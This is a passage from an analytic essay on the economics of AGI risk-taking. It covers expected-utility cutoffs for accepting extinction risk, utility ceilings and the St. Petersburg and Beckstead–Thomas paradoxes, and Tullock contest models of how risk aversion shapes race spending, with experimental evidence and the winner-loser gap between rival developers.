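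A planner who accepts a large risk may still pay a lot to remove a smaller one. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would take a 45% risk to get 30% growth, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would accept such a large cut because, at 30% growth, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. Even people who think AGI is worth a large gamble should therefore want to spend heavily on making it safer, if the spending reduces the risk.

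Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies rather than a benevolent planner. The careers and public appearances of these people, they argue, suggest unusually little aversion to existential risk, and they might also feel that their rivals leave them no choice. Growiec and Prettner suggest that values of γ at or below 1 partly capture this situation. Public appearances are weak evidence about anyone's utility function, and a founder who risks a fortune may be careful with their life. But if the people in charge had a γ of 1 and everyone else had 1.5, the people in charge would accept nearly four times as much risk, even with Jones's value of life.

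### Disliking extinction as such

Growiec and Prettner warn that γ may be the wrong parameter to use here. It measures how people trade consumption between different years, and nobody knows whether it also measures humanity's willingness to risk extinction. People may also accept a greater risk to their own life than to everyone's, because other people, including their children, normally survive them. They cite an argument from evolutionary theory that natural selection should make creatures more averse to risks that strike the whole group than to equal risks that strike individuals separately.

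They propose to allow for this extra aversion by raising the discount rate, but that can have the opposite effect. In their own results for γ = 2 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% slightly increases the risk that the planner accepts. A more direct approach is to give extinction a lower utility than the individual deaths would add up to. If that utility is −K, and an individual's death still counts as zero, the cutoff becomes

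(u1 − u0) / (u1 + K).

Present utility is 6 in Jones's calibration, so setting K to 6 makes extinction twice as bad as the loss to the people who die in it. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption falls from 14% to just under 8%. Even a planner with linear utility, who has no aversion to risk in consumption, would accept a 43% risk instead of 60% for a tenfold rise in consumption.

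Concern about extinction doesn't limit the acceptable risk the way a ceiling on the prize's value would, though. If u1 can grow without limit, the cutoff approaches 100% for large enough prizes, for any finite K. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than the deaths alone would demand a larger prize for the same risk, but would still accept any risk below 100% if the prize were large enough.

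### Goals that may never level off

Jones's planner gives each additional person equal weight, so if AI changes the size of the population, it also changes when the planner should stop. Suppose that in the year-by-year model AI also makes the population grow by n a year. The expected number of survivors then changes by n − δ a year, and the planner should stop when v(c) = g/(δ − n) instead of g/δ. With growth of 10%, a yearly extinction risk of 1% and population growth of 0.5%, the value of life at which the planner stops doubles from 10 to 20. At γ = 2, consumption would triple before the planner stopped, instead of rising by 57%. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never stops.

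harsimony applies the same idea to the one-time gamble, with an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. A planner who counts people linearly would accept a 52% risk, compared with 30% in Jones's version, where the AI doubles lifespans. With the logarithm of population the figure is 36%, and with a CRRA curve over population it is 8%. The exact numbers are not very reliable. To derive the logarithmic formula, harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the formula initially treats the present population as no better than extinction. But the comparison shows that a planner whose utility levels off in consumption can still accept enormous risks for the sake of more people.

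MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse, examines views on which value is linear in resources, meaning that each additional star system put to good use adds as much value as the last. On such a view, a wonderful civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

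MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the linear view to a choice between a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, with a society like ours but free of its worst flaws, and a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction but has a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future across the reachable universe. With around 10^22 stars available, the linear view values the gamble far more highly. They find this troubling, and add that someone could hold the linear view of value and still believe that taking such gambles is wrong.

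Linear value does not necessarily favour rushing to AGI, because humanity may still be able to settle the stars if it is cautious now. If a safer, slower route has a 90% chance of reaching an equally good future, u0 is 90% of u1, and the highest catastrophe risk worth taking by rushing is 10%, however valuable that future is. A slower route could also lead to a better future. In an illustration by MacAskill, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, but surviving futures are on average only 10% as good as they could be. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of extinction.

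A ceiling on value may not make much difference either, depending on what it applies to. Suppose that N good lives have a total value of N / (N + 10 billion), which can never exceed 1. If there are 8 billion people now and success would raise that to 80 billion, the present is worth 0.44 and success 0.89, so the cutoff is 50%. Now suppose that the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and that 10 trillion people have already had good lives on distant planets. Humanity can then only move the total along a very short, almost straight stretch of the curve, so the cutoff rises to about 90%, as it would be on a linear view. Since the universe is probably vast and may contain many civilisations, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that views with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe are approximately linear in practice.

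The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, but then suffering is hard to account for. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a million galaxies of suffering could exactly cancel out a larger number of happy galaxies. Adding one happy solar system would then turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. If we apply the ceiling only to the good, suffering in one part in 10^22 of a universe-wide civilisation would be enough to spoil it. These problems matter for anyone who wants an exact formula, but they do less to undermine the intuition that a flourishing solar system would be most of what we could reasonably hope for.

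MacAskill has since defended a view called saturationism, according to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*. On this view, welfare creates value, but further lives add none once enough similar ones exist. This would remove the reason to fill galaxies with copies of one ideal mind. Lives of new kinds could presumably still add value, much as new goods do in Trammell's model.

Few people are pure altruists, and self-interested wants usually level off much sooner than altruistic ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that very rich people should therefore spend a growing share of their wealth on altruistic goals. So far they mostly don't. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth might return. Selfish wants can also be linear. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good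 as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies.

Even a very weak linear goal matters when the prize is big enough. Suppose Jones's person with γ = 2 also gains one-millionth of a unit of utility for each multiple of today's consumption they control, perhaps because they would like to build monuments with it. At today's consumption, this goal is too weak to notice in their behaviour. If their consumption rose a million-fold, the goal would add one unit of utility and raise their cutoff from 14% to 25%. At a billion-fold, it would add a thousand units and raise the cutoff to over 99%. So we can't be sure that a ceiling will limit the risk someone accepts unless we know that all their goals have one.

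Rank works differently. The desire for rank has a ceiling because only one person can be first, but making everyone richer does not bring anyone closer to first place. Trammell mentions a model in which people care how their consumption compares with other people's. Someone who became three times richer would have little use for another dollar, but if everyone else became three times richer too, the competition would be as intense as before. Power over other people is similar. Suppose a leader scores death at 0, an ordinary life at 50 and supremacy at 100. They should accept up to a 50% risk of death to become supreme, even though their utility has a ceiling and they may already have all the goods they want. A planner who counts everyone equally would see little or no benefit in the leader's supremacy, because one person's rise in rank is another's fall.

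### The philosophical case for a ceiling

The St. Petersburg game has infinite value for a player with logarithmic utility if each prize is the square of the one before. A game with infinite value can be built for any utility function without a ceiling. If the first prize is worth 2 units of utility, the second 4, the third 8 and so on, each possible flip adds one unit to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. A player with such a utility function should give up everything they have for one ticket, although half of all games end with the smallest prize. Menger's solution works because a ceiling on utility rules out prizes this valuable.

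But a ceiling also has strange implications. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the probability by about 0.1%. Each trade seems clearly better than the last. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of living 10^50,000 more years, and dies that night.

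Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something vastly better. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if the value they assign to outcomes has a ceiling, and reckless otherwise.

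Under the formula for the value of N lives, a timid planner values a trillion good lives at 1 trillion / 1.01 trillion, or just over 99% of the maximum. The planner should refuse to risk a 1% chance of extinction for a trillion trillion good lives, or for any larger number, because a 99% chance of even the maximum is worth slightly less than a trillion good lives for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think that ceilings like this are implausible for many goods, and the refusal seems hard to defend when each life would matter so much to the person living it.

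Timidity seems much more reasonable for one person's consumption. Someone with γ = 2 who is already a thousand times richer than the average American should refuse a one-in-5,000 risk of death, even for unlimited wealth, and many people would agree with that refusal. A ceiling on value is therefore more plausible for the prize in Jones's model than for the number of lives.

Another problem with timidity is that it lets remote events affect what we should do. Adding 10 trillion people on distant planets raised the cutoff from 50% to 90%, though nothing had changed for anyone on Earth. But recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. It also leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one.

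Someone who is unsure which kind of theory is right cannot easily compromise between them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes a person reckless if they weight each theory by how likely it is to be true and maximise expected value. As with the monuments, this is because a tiny linear term eventually outweighs everything else. Uncertainty about γ can have the same effect. If all the curves match at the present, as in Jones's calibration, even a small probability that γ is 1 means that a large enough prize justifies almost any risk.

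The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the paradox by arguing that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is sensible for the devil's last ticket. It is less helpful for AGI, because people mostly argue over probabilities between a few per cent and 75%, and someone still has to decide what to do.

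Menger's argument also does not establish how high the ceiling is. A ceiling a million times the value of the present would make the value of the St. Petersburg game finite, but it would not produce the low cutoffs in Jones's model. The only evidence for a ceiling low enough to produce those cutoffs comes from what people turn out to want.

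## How risk aversion changes effort in a contest

A ceiling on utility limits the risk worth taking for an enormous prize, and it can also limit how much rivals spend competing for it. Economists have studied the effect on spending since the 1980s, mostly in the context of lobbying, where several firms want the same monopoly and each spends money to improve its chances. These contests carry no risk of catastrophe, and the losers lose only what they spent.

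### The Tullock contest

In the two-player version, player 1 spends x, player 2 spends y, and player 1 wins a prize worth R with probability x/(x + y). Both pay for their effort whether they win or lose. A risk-neutral player, meaning one with linear utility, chooses x to maximise

R × x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises player 1's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it is worthwhile as long as R × y/(x + y)² is more than 1. Two identical players spend the same amount, so x = y, and they stop when R/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends

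x = R/4.

For a prize of 100, each player spends 25 on an even chance of winning and comes out 25 ahead on average. If both spent only 1, the odds would be the same and they would save 48 in total. But if only one player cut back to 1, that player would win one time in 26. Spending 25 each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own spending.

With n identical risk-neutral players, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten players competing for a prize of 100 spend 90 in total. In every case spending is proportional to the prize, so if the prize is a thousand times larger, the players spend a thousand times as much.

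### How a ceiling on utility caps effort

The simplest way to add risk aversion is a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(z) = (1 − e^(−az))/a,

where z is the change in a player's wealth and a measures how risk-averse they are. With CRRA, what matters is the size of a bet relative to a person's wealth. With CARA, a person treats a given bet in the same way however rich they are. Utility also has a ceiling, since u(z) can never exceed 1/a.

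A loser ends up with −x and a winner with R − x, so winning instead of losing adds e^(ax) × (1 − e^(−aR))/a to utility. One more unit of effort costs e^(ax) in utility after a loss and e^(ax) × e^(−aR) after a win, and with identical players each happens half the time. The extra unit raises the chance of winning by 1/(4x). Setting the benefit equal to the cost, and cancelling e^(ax) from both sides, gives

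(1/(4x)) × (1 − e^(−aR))/a = (1 + e^(−aR))/2,

and therefore

x = tanh(aR/2)/(2a).

This is the symmetric case of March and Sahm's model in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, neither player spends more than 1/(2a). With a = 1, each player spends 0.23 for a prize of 1, 0.50 for a prize of 10, and still 0.50 for a prize of 1,000. Risk-neutral players would spend 0.25, 2.5 and 250.

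Winning a prize of 10 already raises the utility of a player with a = 1 more than 99.99% of the way from its present level to its upper limit, so a larger prize gives them almost no further reason to compete. They value an even chance of an unlimited prize the same as receiving just 0.69 for certain. They spend 0.50 to get that chance, for a net gain equivalent to 0.19.

CRRA utility also has a ceiling when γ is above 1, but it caps effort at a share of the player's wealth. If the prize is unlimited, each of two identical players spends a fraction 1/(2γ − 1) of their wealth, which is half if γ is 1.5, a third if γ is 2 and a fifth if γ is 3. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and each player would spend about 89% of their wealth on a prize a million times as large as that wealth. A ceiling therefore limits effort however large the prize, but the limit need not be small.

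### Why risk aversion does not always reduce effort

Risk aversion can raise or lower spending in a contest, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Spending more is like buying more lottery tickets, which risk-averse people are less willing to do. But it also makes losing less likely, and risk-averse people pay more for protection against losses. Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, calls these the gambling effect and the self-protection effect.

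The variance of the prize money, p(1 − p)R² for a player who wins with probability p, is highest when p is one half. A small change in effort by one of two evenly matched players therefore hardly changes the variance. In an example by Sahm, a risk-neutral player and a risk-averse player both spend R/4. The risk-averse player has quadratic utility, so they care only about the mean and variance of their wealth.

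Whether two identical players spend more or less than this depends on how the slope of utility changes between losing and winning. The equilibrium condition for any utility function can be written as

x = (R/4) × (average slope between losing and winning) / (average of the slopes at the two ends).

The average slope of the utility function between the loser's and the winner's outcomes measures how much the prize is worth. The slopes at the two ends measure how much utility a unit of effort takes from a loser and a winner. With γ = 2, suppose the loser ends up with 1 and the winner with 4. The slope falls from 1 to 1/16, so the average of the two ends is 0.53, but most of the fall happens near the loser's outcome, so the average over the interval is only 0.25. Each player therefore spends less than half of R/4.

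When utility has a positive third derivative, its slope falls quickly at first and then more slowly as wealth rises. Economists call this property prudence because it makes people save more when their future is uncertain. A prudent person would rather face a given risk when rich than when poor. Spending on the contest makes them poorer while the result is unknown, which gives them a reason to spend less.

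*Risk aversion and rent-seeking* (Millner and Pratt, 1991) found that two identical players who are risk-averse and prudent spend less than risk-neutral players. *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* (Treich, 2009) extended this result to any number of identical players and to many rules for choosing the winner. With two players, risk aversion is certain to reduce effort only if they are prudent. With more than two, each player has less than an even chance of winning, so extra effort raises the variance of their winnings and the gambling effect is stronger.

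A player who is risk-averse but not prudent can spend more than R/4. Suppose two players each want to become richer by half the value of the prize, and value each dollar beyond that target half as much. Each then spends 30% of the prize instead of 25%. Winning is worth 90% as much to them as to a risk-neutral player, but effort costs them only 75% as much on average, because the winner pays for it with money beyond the target.

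CARA and CRRA utility are both prudent, and March and Sahm cite experiments in which more risk-averse people also tend to be more prudent. Risk aversion therefore normally lowers effort. Sahm adds that when two groups are both risk-averse, the more risk-averse one is certain to spend less if it is also more averse to downside risk, which is what prudence describes.

Contestants can also spend money on making the prize larger. *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games* (Konrad and Schlesinger, 1997) found that risk aversion always reduces this spending, although it can either raise or lower spending to win. A larger prize widens the gap between winning and losing, so it adds risk without protecting against a loss. If an AI company's managers are risk-averse, they should therefore cut spending on making a future AGI more profitable before they cut spending on reaching it first.

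### Large contests

The effect of risk aversion is easiest to calculate when there are many contestants, because each spends very little. Hillman and Katz (1984), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power*, studied this case with CRRA utility and found that total spending falls as γ rises. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, derived a general formula. As the number of identical contestants grows, their total spending approaches

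[u(R) − u(0)] / u′(0),

where u(R) is the utility of having won a prize R and u(0) is the utility of staying as they are. This is the utility of the prize converted into money at the contestants' present value of a dollar, so any ceiling on utility also caps the total.

With γ = 2, the contestants' total spending is 91% of the prize if the prize is a tenth of each contestant's wealth, 50% if it equals that wealth, 9% if it is ten times as large, and 0.1% if it is a thousand times as large. Total spending never exceeds one contestant's wealth, however large the prize. This formula omits the value of staying alive, which largely determines the acceptable risk in Jones's model, because nobody's life is at stake in the contest.

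Risk aversion can also make the outcome of a contest harder to predict, because there can be more than one equilibrium. In an example by Cornes and Hartley, ten identical players with the utility function c − 0.45c² compete for a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, all ten spend 0.056. In others, any three players spend 0.184 each and the other seven stay out. With this utility function, people become more risk-averse as they get richer, so a player who has already spent a lot minds the remaining risk less than one who has spent nothing. But most people seem to become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, and March and Sahm cite a proof by Yamazaki that there is only one equilibrium as long as nobody's absolute risk aversion increases with wealth.

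Real contestants also differ in how risk-averse they are, and the most cautious drop out of large contests. Suppose the prize is practically unlimited and two contestants with a = 0.1 spend 5 each. Someone with a = 1 would gain at most 1 unit of utility by winning, and spending a first unit would give them only about a one-in-ten chance of doing so, so they should stay out. Two bold contestants are therefore enough to keep out any number of cautious ones, and total spending is 10 instead of the 1 that the cautious contestants would spend among themselves.

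For the same reason, Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, warn against assuming that risk aversion will keep total spending low in a large contest. They describe a contest in which every player is risk-averse, yet total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the contest grows. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take risks. If so, this kind of selection could be part of the reason, since more cautious people may never have entered the race.

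### Who pays for the effort, and when

These results all assume that contestants pay their own costs whether they win or lose. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) considers contests in which only the winner pays. The main example is a young professional golfer whose sponsor covers all the expenses of competing in return for a share of any winnings. In such contests, more risk-averse contestants put in more effort.

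Suppose each of two players pays for their effort only if they win. If they are risk-neutral, each commits a third of the prize in equilibrium. If they have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), each player's effort x instead satisfies 2ax = e^(a(R − x)) − 1, where R is the prize and a is the coefficient of risk aversion.

| Prize | Both pay, risk-neutral | Both pay, a = 1 | Only the winner pays, risk-neutral | Only the winner pays, a = 1 |
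|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 333 | 992 |

For a prize of 1,000, the risk-averse players go from spending almost nothing to promising away more than 99% of their winnings. Both results follow from the ceiling on utility. Losing most of the 1,000 barely lowers a winner's utility, so players will offer nearly all of it for a slightly better chance of winning.

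This matters for AGI because the people who run AI companies mostly spend other people's money. A founder who sells shares to pay for research is much like the golfer, since investors bear most of the loss if the company fails and take most of the gain if it succeeds. A ceiling on the founder's utility then gives little reason to expect restraint. Investors might impose some, but those who spread their money over many companies can be nearly risk-neutral about each one.

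Similar reasoning applies to limited liability, which lets losers avoid paying some of their debts. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more risk-averse of two contestants always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, but may or may not without it.

Effort also depends on when the players pay for it. Suppose they pay this year and learn next year who has won. The utility gained by winning is at most R times the slope of utility at their normal wealth. Each unit of effort lowers utility by at least that slope, because paying for it makes them poorer this year. So neither player spends more than R/4, whether or not they are prudent. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, found more generally that greater risk aversion reduces effort in contests with this timing. Research on AGI takes years, so this timing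 probably describes it better than a contest in which payment and prize come together.

Contestants may also divide the prize in proportion to their effort, rather than one winner taking it all. Skaperdas and Gan found that risk aversion then makes no difference, because the outcome is certain. But the size of the prize may still be uncertain, as it surely is for AGI. In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016) found that risk aversion always reduces effort in this case. If two players with a = 1 share a prize that is equally likely to be 2 or 10, each spends 0.54, about as much as they would spend for a certain prize of 2.1. Risk-neutral players would each spend 1.5.

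### When a weaker rival is the favourite

March and Sahm also study two players who differ in both ability and risk aversion. Each unit of effort counts double for a player who is twice as able. The more able player is always the favourite if both are equally risk-averse, and the less risk-averse player is the favourite if both are equally able. When the more able player is also more risk-averse, the size of the prize determines who is the favourite.

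Suppose that the abler player has a = 1 and that their rival is half as able but has a = 0.25.

| Prize | Chance that the weaker, bolder player wins |
|---|---|
| Very small | 33% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 91% |

For very small prizes, both players are almost risk-neutral, so only ability matters. The less able but bolder player becomes the favourite once the prize exceeds about 4.2. At a prize of 10, the bolder player's effort is 1.8 and the abler player's is 0.09, because the abler player no longer gains enough from matching that effort. This reversal happens whenever the ratio of the players' risk aversion is greater than the ratio of their abilities. If the ability ratio is greater, the abler player remains the favourite however large the prize is.

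More risk aversion can even help a player who is far enough ahead. The favourite's result is already fairly safe, so the self-protection effect can outweigh the gambling effect. But if the favourite's risk aversion keeps increasing, their chance of winning eventually falls.

With CARA utility, a large enough prize makes the bolder player's victory almost certain, but this is an extreme result. March and Sahm repeated their calculations for CRRA utility with γ below 1 and found the same pattern with smaller effects. The effects are also limited when γ is above 1. For example, suppose the prize is unlimited and two equally rich players have γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. If they are equally able, the bolder one spends 60% of their wealth, the other spends 20%, and the bolder one wins three times in four. The odds are even if the cautious player is 1.5 times as able, and the cautious player wins two times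 in three if twice as able.

Winning a race for an enormous prize is weaker evidence of ability than winning a race for a small one, because the winner may have been more willing to lose everything or had more to spend. With an unlimited prize and CRRA utility, being twice as rich helps exactly as much as being twice as able. A race for AGI is therefore a worrying way to select the people who will control it, since willingness to gamble doesn't obviously qualify someone for that role.

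### What people do in experiments

Laboratory contests support the prediction that risk-averse people spend less than others, but not the predicted amounts. Millner and Pratt ran one of the first experiments. *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking* (Kong, 2008) reports that their more risk-averse subjects spent about as much as theory predicts for risk-neutral players, and the less risk-averse subjects spent more. March and Sahm list Anderson and Freeborn (2010) among the later experiments in which risk aversion significantly reduced average effort.

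Overspending is among the most reliable findings in this research. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) traces the finding to Millner and Pratt's experiments and lists many replications. Kong mentions an exception, a one-shot contest for $72 in which subjects spent less than theory predicts, possibly because each had only $20. In a review of the field, Sheremeta concludes that most of the theory's predictions about the direction of changes hold in the laboratory despite the overspending.

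March and Sahm's own experiment allows a closer comparison with theory. They measured the risk aversion of 192 students in Munich by offering each ten choices between €1.80 for certain and a gamble for €4. The students then played 30 contests against randomly chosen opponents, first for a prize of €2 and later for €10, with €6 to spend in each. Before each contest, they learned how often they and their opponent had chosen the certain amount. A risk-neutral person would choose the certain amount four times. The students chose it about five times on average, which corresponds to an a of roughly 0.2 per euro. The table compares the predictions for two players with this a with what the students spent in later rounds, when abilities were equal.

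| | Prize of €2 | Prize of €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for risk-neutral players | €0.50 | €2.50 |
| Prediction for a = 0.2 | €0.49 | €1.90 |
| Average spending | €0.58 | €2.55 |

The students spent more than either prediction. When the prize rose fivefold, their spending rose 4.4-fold, more than the 3.9-fold rise that CARA utility implies but less than the fivefold rise expected of risk-neutral players. These figures show no sign that spending was approaching a cap. The cap implied by the students' choices between small gambles would also be absurd, since someone with an a of 0.2 per euro would never spend more than €2.50 competing with one rival for a million euros. People's choices about a €4 gamble therefore provide little evidence of where their effort would level off for a life-changing prize.

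The experiment only partly supported the idea that boldness can make up for lower ability. When abilities were equal, the higher prize raised the bolder (less risk-averse) player's chance of winning by 8 to 10 percentage points, but only when the difference in risk aversion was small. When the bolder player's effort counted for half as much as their opponent's, the higher prize made no significant difference, and the bolder player's average chance stayed well below 50%. Under CARA utility, a player with a = 0.15 per euro should overtake an opponent who is twice as able but has a = 0.6 per euro once the prize exceeds about €7. A larger prize might still have produced this reversal, but the threshold the model predicts is clearly too low.

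Attitudes to risk alone cannot explain the overspending. Most of the students in Munich were risk-averse, which should have made them spend less than risk-neutral players. In *Resource Allocation Contests*, Schmidt, Shupp and Walker (2006) compared three contests that should be equivalent for risk-neutral players but usually not for others. No distribution of attitudes to risk could account for their subjects' behaviour across all three. An experiment co-authored by Sefton (2013) suggests that the chance of winning outright is part of the cause. Average spending settled at the predicted level when contestants shared the prize in proportion to their spending and saw only their own earnings, but total spending usually exceeded the prize's value when one contestant won everything.

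Wealth also affects bids in ways that the standard utility curves do not predict. Chowdhury and coauthors gave some contestants an extra payment, win or lose, that they could not spend on the contest. These contestants bid less than others with the same budget. The experimenters explain this with a model of risk aversion, but with CRRA utility, extra wealth should make two identical players bid more.

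Some caution may come from a dislike of losses rather than from the curvature of utility. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox*, model players who value a dollar gained at only a fraction of a dollar lost. If the fraction is one half, two players competing for a prize R spend R/5 each instead of R/4, and many players together spend half of the prize instead of nearly all of it. But this kind of loss aversion doesn't cap effort, because spending still doubles when the prize doubles.

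Kong tested this prediction with 60 students in Nottingham. She first measured their loss aversion as the ratio of what they would accept to give up a coffee mug, a notebook and a box of chocolates to what they would pay to get the same goods. The ratio averaged 1.52 in the more loss-averse half of the students and 1.03 in the other half. The students then played 30 rounds of the contest in groups of three. At these ratios, the more loss-averse students should each spend about 18% of the prize and the others about 22%. The more loss-averse students did spend less, but both halves spent more than predicted, and the difference between them shrank as they gained experience.

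Outside the laboratory, contestants may spend less than the theory predicts. Cornes and Hartley cite an estimate by Hazlett and Michaels that applicants in American lotteries for mobile telephone licences together spent about 38% of the licences' value preparing their applications. With many risk-neutral applicants, the figure should be close to 100%. The licences were worth far more than any prize in these experiments, so risk aversion at high stakes could explain the difference, but loss aversion would explain it equally well.

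## How the gap between winning and losing shrinks or grows

In the contests described so far, losers lose only what they spent. The loser of an AGI race would live in a world that the winner has transformed, and could end up much richer or poorer than today. A racer who expects a rival to build AGI anyway therefore cannot preserve the status quo by holding back. They have to compare winning safely with the rival winning safely. The difference in utility between these two outcomes is the winner-loser gap. This gap can be very small even when the prize is enormous, if the loser gets a share.

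### When the loser also gets rich

Suppose the loser always ends up with 80% of the winner's consumption. Jones's calibration sets the average American's consumption today at 1, the utility of that consumption at 6, and the utility of death at 0. With linear utility, the utility gap between winning and losing is 0.2 times the winner's consumption, so it grows without limit as the prize grows. With logarithmic utility, the gap is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, however large the prize, because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. With γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c, so the gap is 0.25 divided by the winner's consumption and shrinks towards zero as the prize grows.

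Now suppose that a racer is sure to lose, but can make sure of winning by accepting an extra probability p of extinction. Write uW for the winner's utility and uL for the loser's. The racer should accept if (1 − p) × uW is more than uL, which gives

p < (uW − uL) / uW.

This is the usual risk cutoff, except that the baseline is the rival's safe win instead of the present. If the rival's attempt might also cause extinction, the formula gives the fraction of the remaining chance of survival that the racer would give up.

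| Winner's consumption, relative to today's | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 13% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 19% | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 1.1% | 0.000004% |

In the first row, winning only preserves today's consumption, and the most risk-averse racer accepts the most risk because losing 20% of that consumption hurts them most. For large prizes, more risk-averse racers accept less risk. Someone with γ = 2 would accept a 14% risk of catastrophe to go from today's consumption to unlimited consumption, but almost no risk to get unlimited consumption from their own AGI if a rival's AGI would give them 80% as much.

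This depends on the loser getting a share. If the winner's consumption rises a hundredfold and the loser's stays at today's level, the racer should accept a risk of 94% with linear utility, 43% with logarithmic utility and 14% with γ = 2. The 14% figure is essentially Jones's cutoff again, because the alternative to winning is today's consumption.

### A ceiling on utility is not a floor

With γ = 2, utility cannot rise above 7, but it can fall without limit, because −1/c becomes hugely negative as consumption approaches zero. Utility reaches zero at one-seventh of today's consumption. Under this formula, a loser with less than that is worse off than dead, so a racer who expected such a defeat should accept any risk of extinction, even certainty, to avoid it.

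Fear of losing has a large effect well before that point. Suppose winning brought no new wealth and only let the racer keep today's consumption. The table shows the extinction risk worth taking to avoid defeat in that case.

| Loser's consumption, relative to today's | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| One fifth | 13% | 27% | 67% |
| One tenth | 15% | 38% | any risk |

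The same curvature that reduces the value of extra wealth therefore increases the fear of subjugation. If defeat would cost a racer with γ = 2 four-fifths of their consumption, they would accept a 67% risk of catastrophe to keep what they have, and only 71% if victory also made them a hundred times richer. Two governments with little use for the prize could still race very dangerously because each feared what the other would do after winning.

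Part of this result is an artefact of the formula, since many people with less than a seventh of the average American's consumption plainly value their lives. Using the higher consumption figure that lowers v to 4.5 makes the problem worse, since utility then reaches zero at about $10,000 a year. Jones also mentions the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, because someone who dies loses that consumption anyway. With γ = 2, the formula breaks this rule below two-sevenths of today's consumption, so it gives wrong values even at some consumption levels where it still implies that life is better than death.

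A simple fix is to keep Jones's curve above two-sevenths of today's consumption and replace the rest with a straight line down to zero utility at zero consumption. The line has the same slope as the curve where they meet. With this change, a racer would accept an 80% risk of extinction to avoid falling to a tenth of today's consumption, rather than any risk, however high. They would accept 59% to avoid falling to a fifth, rather than 67%. The new figures are still about twice those for logarithmic utility, so the fear of a bad defeat does not depend on the formula's absurd treatment of poverty.

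*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* proposes several utility functions that have both a ceiling and a floor, and links this property to relative risk aversion that rises with consumption. CRRA utility cannot have both, because γ is constant and would have to be below 1 for a floor and above 1 for a ceiling. The missing floor therefore comes from the choice of a convenient formula, not from evidence about how people regard poverty.

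Still, the utility of death may be too high a floor for some defeats. A loser might face slavery or torture, which some people would consider worse than dying, and consumption is a poor measure of either. People have often risked death in war to avoid conquest, even when they could have expected to eat about as well as before.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved players forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned them more right away, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, and players were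 more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

This only weakly supports the idea that the state of a race can matter more than the racers' general taste for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of race position, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, and losing a game for small stakes is very different from subjugation.

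### Why a thousandfold gain is easier to share

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk that AI could make the world so much richer that fighting over shares of the wealth would no longer make sense. He calls outcomes in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia", after the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

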